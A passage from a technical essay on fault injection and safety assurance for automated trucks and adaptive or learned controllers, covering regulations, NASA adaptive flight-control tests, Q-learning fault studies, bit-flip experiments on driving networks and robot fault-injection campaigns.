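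After deployment, manufacturers have to monitor performance and report significant safety events, though the details are still developing. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission also presented research on safety performance indicators (SPIs), based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring this distance helps assess how a vehicle drives, but it wouldn't reveal a broken lidar monitor.

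China has gone furthest in turning the shared text into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and continuous monitoring.

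### Vehicle inspections

Cars and trucks in many countries already go to a workshop for regular inspections, which would be a convenient time to repeat a test. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article about an EU research project, says that current inspections weren't designed for systems this complex. It describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

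Proposed EU inspection rules, apparently still under negotiation in June 2026, would partly change this. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) lists checks of stored trouble codes, the software version, the warning lamp and the physical condition of parts. These checks might reveal a corroded lidar connector or an unapproved update. But a trouble code is stored only if a monitor detects a problem, so a monitor that never triggers leaves no code. To find such a monitor, an inspector would have to interrupt the lidar data and see whether an alarm appears.

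### Periodic tests in plants and aircraft

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, covers electronic safety systems in many industries. Its 2010 edition highly recommends "fault insertion testing", its name for fault injection, when a design must detect at least 90 per cent of dangerous hardware failures by itself. The standard requires extensive documentation and an independent functional safety assessment, although it doesn't call the result a safety case. Any later modification needs an impact analysis, and the affected parts must repeat the relevant stages.

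IEC 61511 adapts these principles to the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. Before start-up, the operator has to confirm that the safety system responds properly to invalid sensor readings and to a loss of power or compressed air. These checks are simple fault injections, although the standard doesn't call them that.

The standard then requires proof tests for as long as the plant runs. Technicians must follow a written procedure and test the whole chain from the sensor to the valve, though they can test its parts at different intervals. The operator sets the interval from the calculated probability of failure on demand and reconsiders it as test results accumulate. If a test reveals a defect, technicians repair it and test again. The operator must also compare the actual rates of failures and demands with those assumed in the design, the same comparison used in a dynamic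 safety case.

Periodic testing is the strongest continuing duty in any of these rules because it doesn't depend on an accident or a software change. A valve that has worked for ten years still needs its next test. IEC 61511 doesn't require a safety case by that name, but the law may. Britain's offshore regulations, introduced in response to the Piper Alpha fire, require operators to keep a safety case and review it thoroughly at least every five years.

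Aviation has a similar duty for hidden failures. If an airliner's safety assessment depends on finding a hidden failure within a certain number of flight hours, the approval can include a certification maintenance requirement, which is a scheduled check that the airline can't drop on its own.

### Rules for controllers that learn

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has explicit provisions on "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that a machine can change by learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any such change that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the machine. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Changes that the machine makes to its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, must not create a hazard. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any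 time.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess the conformity of safety functions based on self-evolving machine learning. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. Faults in the hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations, but the regulation does not specify how to demonstrate this. It requires technical documentation instead of a safety case.

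Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Other articles require technical documentation, testing before sale and a plan for monitoring afterwards. If a provider describes certain future changes in advance, changes within those limits don't need a new conformity assessment.

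These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to driverless trucks or aircraft, which the Act leaves to vehicle and aviation law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

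The European aviation regulator, EASA, is more restrictive. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models trained before approval and then frozen, so a company seeking to certify an aircraft controller that learns in flight would have no agreed method of showing that it complies. Under the guidance, applicants should still collect data for continuous safety assessment while a frozen model is in service. EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025.

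UN vehicle regulators are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Japan proposed reviewing how the new rules fit "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the concerns as limited visibility into the systems' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. A separate UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

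### Fixed approval or continuing duties

EASA insists on a frozen model. A fixed approval is attractive because it gives everyone a stable object to judge. The truck's 2,995 successful runs are evidence for one version, and an authority can say exactly what it approved only if that version stays the same. Mutual recognition also depends on a fixed version, because a country that accepts a foreign approval without further checks needs to know which vehicle the approval describes.

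Responsibility is also clearer when one organisation holds it. The EU's valet-parking rules make the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, even if another company operates the system. When several organisations have to monitor, update and inspect a vehicle, each can assume that another is looking for defects. A promise of later monitoring may also tempt an authority to accept a weak safety case initially, so that the missing evidence has to come from operating the system around the public, who are exposed to any defects.

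The vehicle on the road soon differs from the one that was approved, much as the 737 MAX that entered service no longer matched Boeing's assessment of MCAS. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework but not as the "definitive validation" of the technology.

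The continuing duties in the vehicle rules mostly involve reporting events after they happen, so a broken monitor can go unnoticed until a lidar fails. If an update broke the lidar monitor throughout the earlier fleet of a thousand trucks, the first natural lidar loss would come after about two and a half days on average, compared with about eight months in a fleet of ten. If the truck then braked late but hit nothing, the operator might not realise it had to report the event.

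Combining the two approaches seems better than choosing between them. An authority can approve a fixed version and require a new assessment for any change that affects an approved claim. UN Regulation No. 156 already works roughly like this for software updates. The vehicle rules have no equivalent of the proof test for mechanisms that ordinary driving never exercises. Requiring a lidar interruption at each inspection, with the truck parked, would add little cost or danger. It would test only the detection claim, but that claim is the most likely to fail unnoticed.

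The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Fault injection before approval or use | Safety case | Continuing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (voluntary) | Recommended or highly recommended, depending on the level | Required | Field monitoring; impact analysis after changes |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | No fixed programme; developer justifies the tests | Required | SPIs and updates to the argument |
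| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | Required for at least one unit | Safety concept with analysis | Incident monitoring and reporting |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (in force) | Required for at least one unit | Safety concept and lifetime risk documentation | In-use reporting |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (needs national rules) | Mostly left to the manufacturer's safety case | Required | In-service monitoring and reporting |
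| IEC 61508 (voluntary) | Highly recommended for high diagnostic coverage | Equivalent documentation and assessment | Maintenance; reassessment after changes |
| IEC 61511 (voluntary) | Simulated faults during validation | Equivalent documentation and assessment | Periodic proof tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | No method specified | Technical documentation | Records of safety-related decisions |
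| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Testing required, no method specified | Technical documentation | Post-market monitoring |
| EASA machine learning guidance (frozen models only) | No fixed programme | Safety assessment | Data for continuous safety assessment |

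## What can fault injection show about a controller that adapts while it runs?

In the examples so far, the tested system changed only when someone installed an update, replaced a part or let one wear out. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it operates. Two trucks that left the factory with identical software can therefore respond differently to the same fault a month later. The controller also adapts during a test, so the test itself can change the response. NASA has injected simulated failures into adaptive controllers on piloted aircraft, and its reports show how these problems arise.

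### One update loop

Suppose the truck's steering motor follows the rule

output = effectiveness × command

where a healthy motor has an effectiveness of 1 and the command cannot exceed 1. The controller doesn't know the effectiveness, so it keeps an estimate. It divides the output it wants by that estimate to get the command. Cruising round a long motorway bend takes an output of 0.5, so with an estimate of 1 the controller commands 0.5.

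A fault now cuts the effectiveness to 0.6. In each cycle, the controller does three things:

1. It predicts the output: estimate × command = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. It measures the actual output, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and subtracts the prediction, which gives an error of −0.2.
3. It adjusts the estimate by learning rate × error × command. With a learning rate of 1, the new estimate is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

In the next cycle it commands 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and gets an output of 0.33. After six updates the output has reached 0.49, and the estimate is close to its final value of 0.6. The controller's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the wanted output, has risen from 1 to 1/0.6 = 1.67.

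Because the adjustment is proportional to the command, the controller can't improve its estimate of the motor on a straight road. It also has no information about the cause of an error, so it adjusts that estimate even when the error comes from a crosswind or a bad sensor. Several of the problems in NASA's flights began with errors that no adjustment could remove.

### Passing the test with no margin left

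Once the controller has adapted, it commands 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 in the bend, and the truck holds its lane and passes the test. Then a car cuts in. The truck needs an output of 0.8 to avoid it, which would take a command of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. The command cannot exceed 1, so the motor delivers only 0.6 and the manoeuvre fails.

The truck's reserve output while cruising fell from 0.5 before the fault to 0.1 after it. A controller with a fixed gain would have delivered only 0.3 in the bend, and the truck would have drifted noticeably. The adaptive controller steers better in ordinary driving, but it prevents the drift that would have revealed the fault. Avižienis and colleagues warn of the same effect in systems that compensate for errors automatically. To expose the lost reserve, engineers must inject the fault, let the controller adapt, and then demand the hardest manoeuvre the claim covers.

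### The same failure with different histories

In 2006 NASA began testing an adaptive controller on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. It used small neural networks, little more than weighted sums of their inputs, to add corrections to a conventional controller. The adaptive controller adjusted the networks' weights up to 80 times a second, based on the difference between the aircraft's motion and the desired response to the pilot, as given by a reference model.

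*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which the team simulated a jammed tail surface by having the computer hold the left stabilator in a fixed position. The two stabilators control both pitch and roll, so a pitch command then had half its normal effect and also made the aircraft roll. The team tried the position needed for level flight and offsets of two and four degrees from it.

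Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 are satisfactory. With no failure and no adaptation, both pilots gave a 2 for precise tracking. With the failure, the ratings were:

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, adaptation off | Pilot A, adaptation on | Pilot B, adaptation off | Pilot B, adaptation on |
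|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-flight position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Two degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Four degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but it also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Pilot B's ratings of 7 come from two such cases. Strangely, the largest offset received his best roll rating. Without adaptation, the three failures should have felt almost the same in formation flight, so to explain the different ratings, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes examined what the networks had learned.

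The team put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft. In both oscillating cases, a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch controller had grown large. It was also fairly large in the third case, but another weight compensated for it. When they raised that second weight in the model from a magnitude of 0.15 to 0.5, the normal roll response returned. The controller hadn't made this change in flight because the roll errors fell inside its dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignores. The team had set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulated flight without a failure, so that the networks wouldn't keep adapting to small errors.

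A single run therefore tests a fault together with one set of learned weights. The pilots also adapted. With the networks' adaptation off, Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between his first and second attempts, and the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally. The pilots' adaptation makes it harder to judge how much the networks helped, and the diagonal movements may also have affected what the networks learned.

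The flights also showed that a mild task can hide lost margin. With a larger offset, the other control surfaces had to sit closer to their limits to balance the aircraft. This made no difference in formation flying, but it made a full-stick roll more likely to drive a surface to its limit.

### Why the gains kept growing

NASA then redesigned the controller. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports tests with a stabilator stuck in its level-flight position. The average ratings for precise tracking were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesign. In banking manoeuvres, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, at least as large with the first version, and 7 with the redesign. The measured errors are stronger evidence than the ratings,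 because the average of 4 corresponds to only three individual ratings in the table above and the average of 5 to only two. Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data.

Their explanation of the first version's problems is useful for planning an injection campaign. One input to that version's networks was the output of the conventional feedback controller, which was calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the computers also meant that a stick movement always produced some error that extra gain could not remove. The weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

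The designers had a mathematical proof that the tracking errors and the weights would stay within bounds, but a bounded oscillation can still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

### Tests that change the controller

In another series of flights, the team made the same F-15 less stable by changing the response of its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. The canards normally moved with the angle of the oncoming air to keep the aircraft stable, and the team multiplied this response by progressively more negative numbers. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports a clear benefit from adaptation. With a multiplier of −1.5, adaptation raised the gain margin from 1.7 to 5.0 decibels, which means that the loop's gain could fall by about 44 per cent, rather than about 18 per cent, before the aircraft became unstable.

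To measure these margins, the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. As expected, the aircraft couldn't keep up with the fastest movements, but the controller treated the lag as an error and changed its weights considerably. When the pilot repeated the sweep without resetting the controller, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the loop's gain had risen, which left less margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The controller did not measure its stability margin, so it would have responded to the loss only after oscillations began.

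The weights also changed during each sweep, so Bosworth had no single controller whose margin he could calculate. He used the average weights over the sweep, which he says he chose "somewhat arbitrarily", though results with weights from other moments suggested that the choice was reasonable. A pilot wouldn't perform such a sweep in normal flight, but Bosworth notes that a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

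The truck could have a similar problem after a routine test. Suppose engineers simulate the steering fault by reducing the motor's output to 60 per cent, wait for the controller to adapt, and restore full output on a straight road. The estimate stays at 0.6 because the controller isn't steering. At the next bend the controller commands 0.83, the healthy motor delivers all of it, and the truck steers 67 per cent too hard until the estimate recovers. With the learning rate used above, most of the excess disappears after one update, but with a slower rate the truck could leave the lane before the estimate recovers.

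### Disturbances that adaptation makes worse

NASA later tested three simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18 fighter. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes two failures that the team simulated by changing the aerodynamic tables in the aircraft's ordinary controller. One cut the pitch damping, the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching, by 80 per cent. The other cut the roll damping by 117 per cent, so that a roll tended to speed up by itself.

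All three adaptive controllers reduced tracking errors and helped the pilots move quickly into position, but they helped less with precise tracking. The most complex controller also made the aircraft handle worse when it had no fault. A pilot rated it 5 for moving into position, a task for which the ordinary controller had been satisfactory. The fault-free reference run in a campaign therefore needs adaptation switched on.

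The worst event combined the roll failure with a common disturbance. The second controller had learned the correct parameter value to cancel the failure. The test aircraft then seems to have come too close to the one ahead, whose wake pushed unevenly on its wings and caused a persistent roll error. In response, the controller moved the parameter back to zero, so it no longer cancelled the failure. Within a few seconds the parameter had moved equally far in the wrong direction, doubling the effect of the failure, and a severe oscillation followed.

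The pilot repeated the run, and the published rating and tracking error come from the second attempt. Hanson and colleagues say the oscillation may have led him to fly that attempt less aggressively. A coverage estimate should still count the first attempt as a failure. Hanson and colleagues also suggest filtering out steady errors before the roll controller learns from them, a method that had already worked for pitch.

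Engineers can easily miss this kind of problem if they inject component faults in calm conditions. The fault injected into the F/A-18 worked as planned, and the controller compensated for it until an ordinary disturbance made the controller undo its correction.

### Instability without a failed component

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft with an adaptive controller, went into a spin at 230,000 feet and almost five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin after about half a minute. Seven seconds later, the control system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive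 flight control system.

The adaptive controller was only part of the cause. The aircraft had already spun before this oscillation began, and *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a systems-level analysis, focuses particularly on the electrical system. But an oscillation like this can occur without a broken part. A control surface that is already moving at its maximum speed, 26 degrees per second on the X-15-3, lags behind its commands. If the loop's gain is high, the late corrections reinforce the motion instead of opposing it. A table of component failures wouldn't include this instability, because the surface and the controller are both working. The controller could also mask real failures. During the test programme, pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the adaptive gain compensated.

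In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers of the time could become unstable without any fault. In their best-known example, the designer models the plant as a simple system that stays stable at any feedback gain, but leaves out a fast response that the real plant also has. The omission has little effect at low gain, but above a gain of about 17 the loop is unstable.

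Suppose the sensor reading contains a small, persistent oscillation. The error contains the same oscillation, so when the controller multiplies the error by the reading, the result is positive on average. The controller therefore raises the gain a little at a time until it passes 17, although a higher gain can't remove the oscillation. Rohrs and colleagues found that even a constant offset could have this effect.

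Short tests can miss this instability. If the gain starts at 5 and rises by 0.01 a second (invented figures), it takes 20 minutes to reach 17, where the loop becomes unstable. Five-minute runs that reset the controller each time could inject every component fault on the list and still miss the instability. For an adaptive controller, the fault model should also include delays, structural vibration and small persistent disturbances, and some runs need to be long. In flight tests, researchers have injected artificial unmodelled dynamics, based on the Rohrs example, into the control loop of a small unmanned aircraft, and a newer type of adaptive controller kept it stable.

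### Faults during online learning

A brief fault can also have a lasting effect if it strikes while the controller is learning. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, studied this in the laboratory by disturbing a microcontroller while it ran a learning program. In Q-learning, the controller stores a value for each action in each situation, which predicts the total reward that will follow. After each action, it updates the value:

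new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + discounted value of the best next action)

where α is the learning rate. This is another loop of prediction, measurement and adjustment.

A fault that occurred while the controller was only choosing an action could change that action but left the stored values intact, whereas a fault during learning could leave a wrong value in memory and affect later decisions. By the formula, a finite error shrinks with each update if the other values are correct. With α = 0.1, about 12 per cent of it remains after 20 updates of the same value. An infinite value stays infinite, because any fraction of infinity is infinite.

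In a simulated traffic-light controller that learned as it ran, one injected infinite value corrupted less than 4 per cent of the stored values but increased the accumulated waiting time by a factor of 148. The share of stored values corrupted is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Experimenters have to keep the controller running after the fault has gone and measure the effect on traffic.

Slooff and colleagues also kept three copies of the values and used majority voting. This corrected the faults they injected into the traffic-light controller, though a disturbance could still halt the device. Voting can't correct a wrong reward, because all three copies are updated from it, and it doesn't protect the voting program itself. The researchers searched for disturbances that worked, so they warn against using their fault counts to compare the programs' vulnerability. A version of Q-learning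 designed for uncertain environments also kept the infinite values. Checking for impossible numbers and rejecting them before they are stored would prevent that error, but it wouldn't catch a plausible wrong value.

### Testing from saved states

Engineers can keep a test from permanently changing the controller by saving the controller's state beforehand and restoring it afterwards. The truck's estimate would then return to its original value of 1 after the steering test. The saved state has to include the learned parameters and everything else that carries over from one cycle to the next, such as accumulated errors. Restoring it also erases anything the controller correctly learned during the test, so the controller would lose any adaptation to a real fault that began during that time.

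Engineers can also use saved states to test how a controller responds to the same fault after different operating histories. They can copy the parameters from trucks in service, load each set into a test bench and inject the fault. They can't test every possible state. The F-15's three networks had a total of 23 weights, and even if each weight could only be at its upper or lower limit, there would be 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations.

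A random sample is more practical. If engineers draw 2,995 pairs, each combining a fault with a saved state, and the truck handles them all, the zero-failure rule supports a claim of 0.999 coverage for that mix of faults and states. If all the runs start from factory settings, they support the claim only for a truck that has learned nothing yet. The states should come from many trucks and dates, because a hundred states saved from one truck on one afternoon would be nearly identical.

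Even a good sample goes out of date as the fleet keeps learning. The truck can check for this by comparing its current parameters with those engineers tested. Engineers using the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues could record "the parameters are within the tested region" as an assumption behind the claim, with a monitor that reopens the claim if the assumption fails. The monitor should check parameters in combination. In the F-15's two oscillating cases, one weight caused trouble only because a second weight was too small to compensate.

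### Limiting, freezing and monitoring adaptation

Limits on the parameters reduce the number of states to test and can keep a fault visible. Suppose the truck's steering gain cannot exceed 1.25. The controller can then compensate fully until effectiveness falls below 1/1.25 = 0.8, and at 0.8 the motor can still deliver the 0.8 needed for the evasive manoeuvre. If effectiveness falls to 0.6, the output in the bend is only 0.5 × 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.375, and the truck drifts noticeably. But the limit makes the truck steer worse in the bend than it otherwise could. One weight in the F-15's controller often reached its limit in formation flight, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have allowed better pitch tracking.

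Freezing the parameters goes further and gives engineers a fixed controller to test, as EASA requires for machine-learned models. But a controller frozen before a failure can't compensate for it, so the F-15 would have kept its 18 per cent margin after the canard failure instead of reaching 44 per cent. Freezing at the wrong moment could be worse. If the F/A-18's controller had frozen just after the wake encounter, it would have kept the value that doubled the failure. A freeze command therefore needs to load a set of parameters that engineers have already tested.

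The redesigned F-15 controller used milder measures. It learned more slowly during aggressive manoeuvres, when large errors are weak evidence of damage, and steadily reduced weights that it no longer needed. Burken and colleagues admit that there is no principled reason why weight decay should always help, although it usually does. They changed five aspects of the design at once, so the flights can't show how much each contributed.

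The most direct remedy for a hidden loss of margin is to measure the margin. The truck can calculate its greatest available output by multiplying its estimate of effectiveness by the maximum command. After the fault this is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so an alarm set at 0.8 would go off while the truck was still holding its lane. The operator could then lower the speed limit or take the truck out of service. The alarm depends on an up-to-date estimate, so a long straight road would delay it.

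A stability margin is harder to measure during operation. Bosworth suggests including the margin in the adaptation, or making the reference model less demanding after a failure so that the controller doesn't keep raising its gain. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes another NASA controller, which lowers its overall gain when it detects unwanted oscillations such as structural vibration. The controller can respond only once the oscillation is large enough to detect, so engineers need to test whether it responds in time.

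Fault injection can test the truck's margin alarm. Engineers could reduce the motor's effectiveness to 0.7 while the truck cruises round a bend on a test track. The controller would raise its command to about 0.71 and hold the lane, so the run should pass only if the alarm sounds.

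## What can fault injection show about a learned controller?

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples or by trial and error. Many such controllers stop learning before they are put into use, which avoids the problems of adapting during operation. But nobody wrote down the rules that a trained network follows, so engineers have no list of its possible mistakes to inject.

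Suppose the truck uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. The network combines the pixel values with millions of stored numbers, called weights, in a series of layers. Training sets the weights. The truck might then fail to brake for a pedestrian for any of these reasons:

- A hardware fault corrupts the network. For example, a cosmic particle flips a bit in memory and changes a weight.
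- The network is sound but its input is faulty. Mud covers part of the lens, or an image arrives half a second late.
- Nothing has broken. The image is clear and the computer works, but the network doesn't recognise a person carrying a large sheet of plywood, perhaps because nobody in the training images looked like that.

Under Avižienis and colleagues' definitions, the network's failure to detect the person carrying plywood would still result from a fault somewhere in the training data or the design. But engineers can't trace that fault to a particular weight, so they can't inject another like it. They can inject hardware and input faults directly, but when a mistake has neither cause, they can only imitate it, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from the network's output. This test shows how the rest of the truck responds to the mistake but not how often the network makes it.

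### Corrupting the network

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) flipped bits in the weights of two driving programs and tested them in a simulator. The programs were Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research program that drives by itself, and OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models. Before each run, the researchers flipped two of the 32 bits in one weight and left it changed until the run ended.

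LBC has about 21 million weights, which gives about 10.5 billion ways to flip two bits of the same weight. (The paper's figure of 21 billion counts each pair twice.) The researchers therefore tried 1,000 random faults, then concentrated on the 500 weights and the 50 weights that seemed most important. They scored each weight by

importance = (gradient × weight)²

where the gradient measures how quickly the network's error changes as the weight changes. A weight scores highly if it is large and the error is sensitive to it.

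| Weights changed | LBC runs with an accident | OpenPilot runs with a hazard | OpenPilot runs that returned control to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% | 21.0% |
| 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

A hazard meant following another vehicle too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set distance. LBC has no safety checks, and all its hazards ended in accidents. OpenPilot had accidents in at most 0.5 per cent of runs, because it can hand control to a driver.

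Faults in the 50 most important weights caused almost nine times as many OpenPilot hazards as random faults, yet OpenPilot issued takeover requests to the driver slightly less often. Engineers who tested its checks only with random faults would therefore overestimate how well the checks handle the worst faults. Results from targeted faults are no better as estimates of coverage, because a cosmic particle is just as likely to hit an unimportant weight as an important one.

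Even the random figure leaves out a possible safety mechanism. Error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits but can't repair them, so a real computer might raise an alarm and reload the weights. Three flipped bits can escape detection, and Schmedding and colleagues found that these also caused many hazards.

The effect of a flip also depends on which bit is flipped. Computers store each weight in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by about 3 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last of its digit bits changes it by about one part in ten million. Single flips in the exponent caused more hazards than any other kind the team compared.

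Ranger, an existing protection method, tries to limit such extreme values by recording the range of values inside the network during fault-free runs and clipping anything outside it. In four case studies on LBC, a fault in layer 10 or layer 30 caused an accident in every run without Ranger and in none with it. But a fault in layer 37 caused an accident in every run even with Ranger, and for layer 38 the accident rate only fell from 84.7 to 78.4 per cent. These layers are at the end of the network, where a clipped value can still be far from the correct one and little processing remains to dilute the error. Engineers who injected faults only into earlier layers might have concluded that Ranger's coverage was perfect.

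Some faults also stay dormant until the vehicle makes a particular manoeuvre. LBC has separate final layers for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane, so a fault in the left-turn layer would have no effect on a straight road. The network outputs five points for the vehicle to steer through. One fault in the left-turn layer moved only one of these points, but the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

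Random hardware faults looked much less dangerous in an earlier study of two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) ran 5,000 random injection experiments over several weeks without causing any safety hazards. Of the single-bit faults, 1.93 per cent led to a wrong driving command, and the vehicle recovered every time. Another 7.35 per cent of the injections crashed or froze the software, which the team expected a backup system to handle.

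The duration of the faults probably explains much of the difference. A flipped bit in DriveAV or Apollo corrupted one calculation in systems that repeat their calculations 60 to 100 times a second, while a changed weight in LBC or OpenPilot corrupted every calculation for the rest of the run. The industrial systems also smooth their commands and track objects from one image to the next.

### Searching for the dangerous moment

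Jha and colleagues built DriveFI to find the moments when a brief fault does matter. It measures safety by

margin = distance the vehicle can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

and looks for cases where the margin is positive without the fault but zero or negative with it. Simulating every case would take too long, so DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, to predict the vehicle's speed and direction one step after a fault. It learns these probabilities from simulated runs with and without faults. A calculation of the stopping distance then gives the new margin.

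The researchers listed 98,400 faults, each of which set the output of one software module to an extreme value. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The search selected 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards in simulation. The hazardous faults came from only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one scene, a car cut in front of the test vehicle at motorway speed and reduced the test vehicle's margin from 20 metres to 2. The injector then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the test vehicle crashed. It might well have coped with the same fault if the margin had still been 20 metres.

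The paper compares the 561 selected faults with 5,000 random experiments that found no hazards. This comparison probably overstates the search's advantage. If at least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults are hazardous, 5,000 random picks from the list should include about 23 hazardous faults. The random experiments found none, which suggests that many of them used milder faults, such as flipped bits in the graphics processor. The search was still far faster than simulating the whole list.

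### Faulty inputs to a sound network

Input faults are easier to inject, because engineers can alter an image or an instruction without changing the weights. Tian, Li and colleagues did this in *EAST* (2026) with two learned robot controllers in simulation. Both receive camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and one also takes a written instruction. The six tasks included passing a block from one arm to the other and opening a microwave.

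The team used eight kinds of fault. Three affected what the controller received, by hiding an object in the camera image, removing an object from the instruction or swapping two objects in it. Two changed an object's position or friction. The other three tested the response to disturbed commands rather than inputs, by overriding the gripper, delaying an arm or making one arm release a block too early.

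Not every fault applies to every task and controller, which left 74 possible combinations. Each of the team's five campaigns attempted all 74 but produced valid evidence for only 63. A run was valid only if the records confirmed that the fault had taken effect and contained enough data to judge the result.

Nearly all the missing evidence seems to concern the gripper fault. This fault accounts for 12 of the 74 combinations, and the pooled records contain no invalid runs for the other 62. Since the campaigns covered 63 combinations in total, they apparently got valid gripper evidence for only one, even though the fault had worked in all 200 runs of an earlier check. The total coverage figure does not show that almost all the evidence for one fault type is missing.

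The controllers violated a safety requirement in 182 of the 515 valid runs. In 82 of those runs, they also completed the task, so engineers who checked only for completion would have missed 45 per cent of the violations. In one run, the researchers changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place but later completed the original task. It passed because the success check still used the original instruction, so a robot that correctly followed the altered instruction would have failed.

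The safety check in this example counted any release more than 5 centimetres off horizontally or 3 centimetres off vertically as a violation. An error that large could be serious if the container holds acid but trivial if it is empty. The early-release fault led to a violation in all 200 runs of the earlier check, but making a robot let go before the other arm is ready is almost the violation itself, so the result shows little about how the controller responds to faults.

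Tian and colleagues also tried choosing suitable faults at random. With the same number of tests, random selection found 39 distinct patterns of failure and their systematic method found 27, but random selection produced valid evidence for only 53 to 59 combinations per campaign. Engineers who want to cover a list of faults and also discover unexpected behaviour should probably use each method for some of their runs.

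The team also ran the tasks 600 times without injecting a fault and recorded no safety failures. This isn't evidence that the controllers are safe in normal operation, because the team's definition of a safety failure requires exposure to an injected challenge. If a robot had dropped a block in one of these runs, the drop would not have counted.

### Imitating mistakes that have no fault

In Schmedding and colleagues' study, OpenPilot crossed a lane line in 10 per cent of the runs without injected faults, though these were mostly minor errors. To study the consequences of more serious mistakes, engineers can leave out the network and alter the information it would normally pass on.

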